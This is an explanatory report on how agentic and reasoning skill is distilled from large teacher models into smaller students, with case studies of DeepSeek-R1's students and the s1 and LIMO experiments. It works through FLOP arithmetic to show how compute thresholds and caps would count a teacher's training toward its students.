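# Distilling the agentic skill of frontier models into models trained below compute caps

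## What distillation is and what a compute cap counts

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and far more expensive to train. Developers distil because small models are faster and cheaper to run, and because a small model with a good teacher tends to be more capable than the same model trained alone. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train any one model. Distillation lets a student gain skill from computation used earlier on a different model, so whoever writes the cap has to decide whether that computation counts toward the student's total.

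### From predicting text to acting

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is mostly good for continuing whatever text it receives.

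Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller, curated dataset of worked solutions, examples of tool use, and instructions with good answers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), says that pre-training a large commercial model takes months, while fine-tuning typically takes minutes to hours.

Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains a model on its own attempts. A scorer grades each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a simple program that checks the answer or runs the code. No one has to write a good solution beforehand, but the model has to succeed some of the time so that training has successful attempts to reinforce.

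The same amount of computation improves skill much more in some of these stages than in others. In a joint post, the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, which had extra RL for reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computation used to pre-train GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published the figure or said whether o1 was built on GPT-4o. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 write for longer before answering. Training computation is therefore a loose guide to skill even without distillation.

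A language model becomes an agent mostly through ordinary code. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the program that wraps around it. The harness sends the model a prompt, runs any tool the model calls, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the process. In an example from their textbook, a user asks what the weather in Leiden will be at the weekend and whether to bring an umbrella. The model calls a forecast tool, which returns rain for Saturday and clear skies for Sunday, and then recommends bringing the umbrella on Saturday.

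A trajectory is the full record of such a task, including the reasoning, the actions and what the tools returned. A serious programming task can take hundreds of steps. Agentic skill is the ability to work through them by choosing sensible actions, noticing when one fails, and trying something else.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

Distillation is older than language models. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, traces it to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 trained a small classifier on synthetic data produced by a large model. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and its classic form.

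They started from a side effect of ordinary training. A network that sorts pictures into classes gives a probability to every class, and the wrong classes are not all equally wrong. A picture of a BMW may have only a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of passing for a carrot. Those ratios carry information about how the network generalises, and a label that reads only "BMW" throws them away. So Hinton and colleagues trained the student to reproduce the teacher's whole set of probabilities. Since the informative ones are often minute, they flattened the distribution first. A network computes a raw score zᵢ for each class i and converts the scores into probabilities by

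qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher T brings the probabilities closer together, so the small ones weigh more in the student's training.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, with 10,000 test images, the researchers' large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the smaller network trained without it had no protection against overfitting. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images and trained it by distillation again. At first it got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, but after they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of them. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities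 on other digits. Distillation therefore makes it harder to infer a model's abilities from its own training run.

In a language model, the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the student has a target at every position in the text. Training minimises the divergence between the teacher's next-token distribution q and the student's p, summed over positions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p), which is zero when the two distributions agree. This form of distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, and its standard versions also require the teacher and student to share a vocabulary.

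The other basic form requires only text. The teacher writes answers, reasoning traces (its step-by-step working) or trajectories, and the developer fine-tunes the student on them. The two forms are closely related mathematically, as van Duijn and colleagues show. A developer who has only the text sees the token the teacher picked but not q. Putting all of the probability on that token reduces the divergence to −log p(token), which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so anyone who can fine-tune a model can distil from text.

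The owners of leading models also provide outputs as text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) cites GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as teachers that outsiders can reach only through their written outputs, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes the same limit for web agents. Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for matching the teacher's internal outputs and classes training on written outputs as "synthetic data", whereas van Duijn and colleagues call both distillation. The wider sense suits agents better, because a trajectory is text. The difference in terminology matters because lawmakers sometimes treat the two kinds of training differently.

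Distillation may transfer only some of a teacher's ability. Van Duijn and colleagues cite research in which students picked up a teacher's style but lagged on factual accuracy, a gap that shows up mostly in targeted tests. They also cite small students that learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long chains.

### Two rules for counting

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. To process one token, a model uses each parameter about once, in a multiplication and an addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Generating text takes only this forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Hence the two rules:

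- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- generation compute ≈ 2 × N × G

N is the number of active parameters, D the number of tokens the model trains on, and G the number it generates. Many models are made up of sub-networks and use only a few of them for any given token, so N includes only the parameters in those few.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies both rules to a late training stage of Tülu 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters. The model in training used 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a frozen reference model that only processed the same text used 2. Over 150 million tokens, the total is about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the original model had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 80,000 times as much.

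The rules are rough, but their errors are all far smaller than the disagreement over distillation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, gives 5 to 8 as the typical range for the multiplier in the training rule. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple rule and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours of use and the share of peak speed they actually reached. Across 23 models, the two approaches differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The simple rules leave out computation that grows with the length of the text, and Erben and colleagues advise more detailed formulas if training moves mainly to sequences of more than 100,000 tokens. Long trajectories could reach that length, and the rules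 would then understate the compute agents use. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models accept any estimate within 30%.

That disagreement is about which compute to count. Epoch AI lists three uses of compute behind a distilled model: training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce outputs for the student. It says policies typically count only the student's training, which can be a small share of the total even for modest models. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

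### Caps and thresholds

A compute cap prohibits anyone from training a model with more than a stated number of FLOP, while a compute threshold only attaches duties to models above the stated number. Most of the figures often cited in this field are thresholds.

- 10²³ FLOP is the mark that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives for identifying a general-purpose AI model.
- 10²⁵ FLOP is the line in the EU's AI Act above which the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", so that its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.
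- 10²⁶ FLOP is the line in American state laws, New York's among them.
- 10²⁴ FLOP is a true cap, in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit.

(The EU amended its Act in July 2026, but rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.)

Regulators favor training compute for practical reasons, according to Erben and colleagues. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with spending, so the burden falls on the richest companies. Most importantly, it has correlated with capability. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, by Epoch AI's account, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Both groups think this link has since weakened. Distillation can also weaken it, because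 the compute that produced a model's skill may be counted toward another model. Erben and colleagues list how to account for distillation among the problems they could not resolve.

### A teacher, a student and two totals

Suppose a teacher has 100 billion active parameters and was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. (These are round, hypothetical figures. Under the training rule they would imply about 170 trillion tokens, so the total is assumed to include a good deal of RL.) The teacher works through many agentic tasks and produces 10 billion tokens of trajectories. The student has 8 billion parameters. Its developer pre-trains it on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then fine-tunes it on the teacher's trajectories in a single pass.

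| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training | given | 10²⁶ |
| Teacher writes the trajectories | 2 × (100 billion) × (10 billion) | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Student's pre-training | 6 × (8 billion) × (15 trillion) | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Student's fine-tuning on the trajectories | 6 × (8 billion) × (10 billion) | 4.8 × 10²⁰ |

Distillation itself takes very little compute. Fine-tuning adds less than 0.1% to the student's pre-training compute, and generating the trajectories with the teacher adds about 0.3%. A developer who generated ten times as many trajectories and discarded 90% of them would still add less than 3%. The teacher would have to generate 3.6 trillion tokens to use as much compute as the student's pre-training. Whether a rule counts generation compute therefore barely changes this student's total, which is about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP either way. That is above the EU's threshold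 for a general-purpose model and below every other threshold in the list, including the proposed cap.

Adding the teacher's own training raises the total to 1.007 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 140 times as much, and puts the student over all four thresholds. The student's parameters and abilities are the same either way. Whether it is classed as a 7 × 10²³ FLOP model or a 10²⁶ FLOP model depends only on attribution, the practice of counting some or all of a teacher's training compute toward its student's total.

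Existing answers differ widely on whether a student's total should include the compute used to train its teacher. The European Commission's guidelines leave it out, while *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal for a cap, would count it in full. Leaving it out lets a developer stay under a cap while drawing on a model trained far above it. Counting it in full is odd in a different way, because the teacher's 10²⁶ FLOP, though used only once, would be added to the total of every student that learned from it, even one that took a few thousand examples. There is no obvious fraction in between, because, as Erben and colleagues point out, no one has a reliable way to convert a gain in a student's ability into a share of the compute behind it.

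A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also make it unlawful to train another teacher like the one in the example, but existing ones could keep generating trajectories unless the law covered them too. Should compute rules count a teacher's training compute toward its students' totals, and what happens to distillation once every new model must stay under a cap?

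## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and six smaller models that it had trained on R1's written reasoning. Anyone could download all seven. DeepSeek disclosed enough about the training for outsiders to estimate the compute used to train R1 and most of the smaller models. The main accounts are the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the supplement to the peer-reviewed version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

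### How DeepSeek trained the teacher

R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. DeepSeek first applied RL to it directly, without worked solutions to imitate, and called the result R1-Zero. At each training step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program checked whether each answer was correct. Answers also earned a reward for following a set format, with the reasoning before the answer.

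The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, grades each answer against the others to the same question. An answer with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no answer stands out from the group and the model learns nothing from the question. This is a serious problem for small models, which fail more often.

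Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The training rewarded only the format and the result, so the habit of rechecking came from RL and what the base model had learned in pre-training. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pre-training text contained a good deal of written reasoning.

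R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand cleaned-up traces, most of them R1-Zero's, and ran RL again with an added reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting checkpoint to generate the reasoning for a much larger training set. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on that set and finished with another 1,700 steps of RL, partly aimed at general helpfulness. The final R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

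### Generating and filtering 800,000 examples

The students learned from the same large training set, so their immediate teacher was the intermediate checkpoint rather than the finished R1. That checkpoint scored 74.0% on AIME.

For each reasoning question, DeepSeek sampled several answers from the checkpoint and kept only the correct ones. When a simple rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek used its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added another 200,000 examples covering writing, factual questions, translation and some software work, many of them from V3's fine-tuning data.

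The final set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Mathematics and programming made up three quarters of the examples.

Because DeepSeek filtered the checkpoint's outputs, a model trained on them could outperform the checkpoint itself. V3-Base fine-tuned on the filtered data scored 78.1% on AIME before any further RL, about four points above the checkpoint. The distilled models were likewise trained on a selection of the teacher's correct outputs, which DeepSeek could only make because it had questions with checkable answers.

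### Scores by student size

Four of the students started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two from Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek fine-tuned each for two to three passes over the examples. It expected RL to improve the students substantially but left it out to show the effect of distillation alone. In the terms used for agents, this is off-policy distillation, meaning the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote.

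The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single answer, except for Codeforces, where it gives a competitive programming rating. GPQA Diamond tests science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
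| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| V3-Base on the same examples | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 1746 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

V3-Base is the fairest comparison for the students because it learned from the same examples, also with no RL afterwards. On AIME, the 14B and 32B students came within nine points of it, but scores fell steeply at smaller sizes, to 55.5% at 7B and 28.9% at 1.5B. Most of that loss doesn't show up on MATH-500, which is easier. The 1.5B student beat GPT-4o in mathematics, as DeepSeek stressed, but did far worse on science questions and LiveCodeBench. The choice of base model also mattered, since the Llama 70B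 student was no better than the Qwen 32B one at competition mathematics.

Smaller students closed much of the gap with larger models when they answered each question many times. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers, the 7B student's AIME score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%. This matched the 32B student's score under the same method and exceeded R1's score with a single answer. If answers are equally long, 64 attempts by the 7B student use about 12 times as much compute as one attempt by R1, based on active parameters, but a cap on training compute would not restrict this use.

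### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32B student, with RL on mathematics, programming and science for more than 10,000 steps. The RL model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled one, and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, against 57.2%. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives averages of 58.45 for RL and 71.55 for distillation over the four tests DeepSeek reported.

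RL probably also used more compute. Each step involved 512 answers. If these were as long on average as the distillation examples, generating and training on all the answers took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly three times as much as fine-tuning the distilled student. DeepSeek concluded that small models relying on RL alone need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones.

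Early in the DeepSeek-R1 project, RL on a 7B model and a 16B model brought no meaningful gains on AIME, and the answers grew longer but also repetitive. A later RL run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for that model's ordinary fine-tuned version. The distilled 7B student scored 55.5%, although it had the advantage of a newer base model.

Other developers have since found a much smaller gap between distillation and RL. *Scale or Reason?* cites a comparison by the French company Mistral on a 24B model, in which distillation averaged 60.71 and RL 58.91. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model DeepSeek used. One is DeepSeek's distilled student, and the other is DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, which other researchers trained with a newer RL method. The RL model averaged slightly higher on three mathematics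 tests, at 93.6% against 91.4%. Those tests are much easier than AIME and both models scored near the maximum, so this is weak evidence that RL has caught up in general. It does suggest that part of the gap in January 2025 came from DeepSeek's particular RL run. Distillation was still cheaper for anyone who already had a teacher model.

Researchers also dispute whether the students gained new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that they did, because the distilled 7B student solved more problems than its base model even when both had many attempts at each one.

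### The compute ledger

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pre-training at 14.8 trillion tokens. For 37 billion active parameters, the training rule gives 6 × (37 billion) × (14.8 trillion), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI made the same calculation and rounded the result to 3 × 10²⁴.

The teacher's later training added little compute. DeepSeek reports 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1 on H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If RL reaches 5 to 20% of peak speed, as Epoch AI assumes, the two runs took between 2.5 × 10²² and 1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1 to 3% of the pre-training compute. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1's training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

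Outsiders could not have worked this out at first. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the first RL run used 6 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek had not published the number of answers per step, so Epoch assumed about 65,000, but the real number was 512. Judging by the GPU-hours, the estimate was at least eight times too high. Any rule that depends on outsiders checking the compute used for RL could face similar errors.

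Generating the examples took even less compute. For the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek kept, the generation rule gives 2 × (37 billion) × (4.3 billion), or about 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU-hours to create its fine-tuning data, which comes to between 0.9 × 10²¹ and 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP at the same range of chip utilization. The difference presumably includes compute used to generate answers that DeepSeek rejected. Even the top of the range is about a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the teacher.

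The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the size of the students' pre-training set as 18 trillion tokens. The 1.5B and 7B students started from mathematical versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba trained on more than a trillion further tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024). The table assumes that Alibaba trained every size on the full set, counts 19 trillion tokens for the two mathematical models, and allows for three passes over DeepSeek's examples.

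| Qwen student | Pre-training (FLOP) | Fine-tuning on the examples (FLOP) | Teacher's pre-training ÷ student's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 19 |
| 7B | 8.0 × 10²³ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.1 |
| 14B | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 2.2 |
| 32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.95 |

Fine-tuning added less than 0.1% to each student model's training compute. Epoch AI said that this small amount of training on reasoning traces could turn a base model into a competent reasoner, and suggested that companies such as OpenAI might therefore want to keep their traces secret.

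The 32B student's base model took slightly more compute to pre-train than the teacher's, so the paper's best-known comparison does not show skill passing from a high-compute model to a low-compute one. The student has far fewer total parameters, 32 billion against 671 billion, and so needs far less memory to run, but a compute cap would constrain the two models almost equally. The Llama 70B student's base took around twice the teacher's compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The 32B result does show that a model can acquire the skill produced by a long RL run by learning to imitate text.

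The smaller students had much less pre-training compute than the teacher, and they kept less of its skill. The 7B student had about a quarter of the teacher's compute and scored 55.5% on AIME, while the 1.5B student had about a nineteenth and scored 28.9%. These are the only two Qwen students that would be legal under the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The 14B student would be at 1.5 times the cap, and the teacher at three times.

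Adding the teacher's pre-training to the totals would raise the 7B student to about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the 1.5B student to about 3.5 × 10²⁴, both well over the cap. A rule that counts teachers' compute would also have to specify which earlier models to include. Alibaba used Qwen2 models with 72 billion parameters to write some of the pre-training text for Qwen2.5. Those models were trained on about 7 trillion tokens, so each took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting one of them as well would bring the 1.5B student to about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly forty times what its own training took.

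The relationships among DeepSeek's models are equally complicated. The company distilled reasoning from an R1-series model into DeepSeek-V3, and used V3 to edit and judge training data for R1. Both were trained from the same base model, so a carelessly written rule would count that model twice. DeepSeek also found many answers by OpenAI models among the web pages in its pre-training data, and says it did not add them on purpose. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek denied R1 depended on rivals' outputs, but American accusers dispute this.

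### Short answers, and small models since

The release showed how well the students could answer self-contained questions in mathematics, programming and science, but not whether they could carry out long tasks. Nearly all the training examples were single exchanges, and DeepSeek warned that this might limit R1 itself in longer conversations. R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. DeepSeek had also done little RL on software engineering, because evaluating each attempt took too long. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, R1 solved 49.2% of the problems and V3 solved 42.0%, a much smaller difference than in mathematics. DeepSeek did not report scores on this test for the students.

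A later test suggests that the small students sometimes copied the form of R1's reasoning without its substance. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested R1 and its 7B and 8B students on questions from the American law-school admission test. In one example, R1 identified the assumption that an argument depended on, while a small model wrote a similar-looking trace but missed the assumption. This single example does not show how common the problem was.

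Small models now score far higher than R1's distilled students. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that scores 94.3% on AIME 2026, about level with open models more than 200 times its size. On AIME 2025 it scores 91.4%, against 87.5% for the May 2025 update of R1. It also succeeded in 123 of 128 attempts at recent programming-contest problems. Its base model comes from the Qwen2.5 family, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens. For a model of this size, that implies at least 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used to pre-train R1.

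Xu and colleagues began with distillation, fine-tuning the model on several correct solutions per problem from unnamed "strong teacher models". They then used RL in mathematics, programming and science, trained the model on the best of its own traces, and finished with a round of RL on following instructions. These later steps are roughly the RL stage that DeepSeek had left to others, with a good deal added, so the result shows how far small models can go with a teacher's help but not how much of the gain came from the teacher.

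Factual knowledge has been harder to fit into a small model. VibeThinker-3B scores 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, while the updated R1 scores 81.0% and the strongest large models about 90%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model needs few parameters to reason about problems with checkable answers, but many to hold broad knowledge. Their tests cover mathematics, programming, science and following instructions, and none involves a long task with tools.

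## The s1 and LIMO experiments: ability revealed or ability taught

DeepSeek's students learned from 800,000 examples. Within weeks of their release, two academic teams also got large gains in competition mathematics by fine-tuning another 32-billion-parameter model on far fewer worked solutions. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817. Both teams suggested that the model could already reason and that the training only brought the ability out, which is called elicitation. Other researchers think distillation can give a student skill it never had. If they are right, a developer can get around a compute cap by using a strong teacher, but if the ability was there all along, the student's own pre-training still limits what it can do.

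### How the teams chose their examples

Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5-32B that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, most of them mathematics problems, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and then every question that Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-32B could answer, which left 24,496. From these they selected 1,000. They took 384 directly from datasets they considered high-quality, and chose the rest by repeatedly picking a subject at random and drawing a question from it, favouring questions with long traces. An AI grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in this final set to be correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted examples of the reasoning process.

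Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems. They discarded those that a 7B mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and kept only problems on which much stronger models, including R1, often failed. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts, R1, DeepSeek's 32B student and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself, so LIMO is only partly a case of distillation. After removing wrong answers, the team selected clearly organised solutions with detailed explanations of the hard steps and frequent checks of the results.

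### Training cost and scores

Fine-tuning s1 took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. That is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at full speed. DeepSeek used about a hundred times as much to fine-tune its 32B student, and the base model's pre-training took more than a hundred thousand times as much. Gemini generated roughly 210 million tokens of reasoning for the full pool of questions. Google has not published the model's size, but a teacher with as many active parameters as R1 would have needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to generate them.

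The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. The s1.1 model is a second version, trained on the same 1,000 questions with traces from R1 instead of Gemini.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as the s1 team lists it | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
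| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as the LIMO team measured it | none | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |

Budget forcing makes a model reason longer without further training. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the program blocks the stop marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work.

The exact size of the gains on AIME 2024 is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the two teams' scores for the same starting model differ by ten points. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, s1 gained about 9 points and LIMO about 15.

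### What changed the results

Choosing the examples carefully seemed to matter more than having many of them. Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 after training on 1,000 carefully selected examples. It scored 36.7% with 1,000 random examples from the same pool, and 26.7%, no better than before training, with 1,000 chosen only for variety of subject. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and brought the score to 53.3%, one more problem correct than with the carefully selected 1,000.

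Ye and colleagues found that training on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems, lowered the model's AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%. When they trained on solutions of varying quality to the same 500 problems, the best solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than the worst. Harder training problems raised the score by a similar amount.

The choice of starting model mattered most. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B, an older model with the same architecture and number of parameters, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, while the newer model scored 57.1% and 94.8%.

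The choice of teacher also mattered. On AIME 2025, a newer set of 30 problems, s1 scored 26.7% when trained on Gemini's traces and 50.0% when trained on R1's. DeepSeek's own 32B student, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 49.6%.

### The case for elicitation

The 1,000 examples in s1 contain about 4.7 million tokens, while Qwen2.5 was pre-trained on up to 18 trillion, nearly four million times as many. So little text seems unlikely to teach competition mathematics from scratch. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of reasoning in pre-training and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues similarly argue that a model that already has the relevant knowledge needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it and room to write long answers. In support of this, the same demonstrations did little for Qwen1.5, which had weaker pre-training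 in mathematics.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ, an Alibaba reasoning model, deliberately damaged them in various ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table shows each resulting model's average score on four mathematics tests.

| Training data | Average score |
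|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |

Training on traces full of false arithmetic still produced more than half of the gain. A student can't learn correct mathematics from statements such as "1+1=3", so it must have already known the mathematics and learned from the traces to try an approach, check it and go back if it fails. Shuffling the steps destroyed that pattern and eliminated the gain. Training on the polished solution alone made the student worse than it was before training.

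The change to the model can also be very small. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95%. Ten thousand 16-bit parameters take up 20 kilobytes, which leaves little room for new knowledge.

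### The case for transfer

The amount of data is weaker evidence than it looks about whether training revealed an ability or taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) shows with simple theoretical models that a single example can remove a great deal of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. It also points out that a hidden ability and a missing one can give the same low score before training.

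They propose to measure how much a model absorbs from its training data. For each example, take the model's prediction error just before it trains on that example, subtract the error that the finished model makes on new examples, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σᵢ [error before example i − final error on new examples]

If the error falls steadily from 2 units to 1 over 10 examples, the error above its final level sums to about 5. If the same fall takes 10,000 examples, the sum is about 5,000. The sum should be smaller when training elicits an ability the model already has than when it teaches a new one. Donoway and colleagues develop the theory on toy models and do not apply it to s1 or LIMO.

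Early attempts to copy a model's outputs had passed on style more than skill. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers impressed human raters but scored about the same as before on benchmarks. Reasoning traces turned out to be much better training material. They show the intermediate steps, including errors and corrections, so copying their style can also improve the answers.

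### Separating the two with repeated attempts

An ordinary test score can't settle the question, because both explanations predict that it will rise. Many researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A hypothetical test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A on 5% of attempts and never solves B. One student only becomes more reliable at A, while the other also learns to solve B some of the time.

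| Model | A | B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 0% | 2.5% | 49.7% |
| Student with elicited skill | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Student with new skill | 50% | 10% | 30% | almost 100% |

The two students look the same with one attempt per problem, but with 100 attempts, the base model catches up with only the first.

Real tests are less clear-cut. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, we can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. A model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Researchers who use pass@k on such tests therefore have to read some of the reasoning to check that it is sound.

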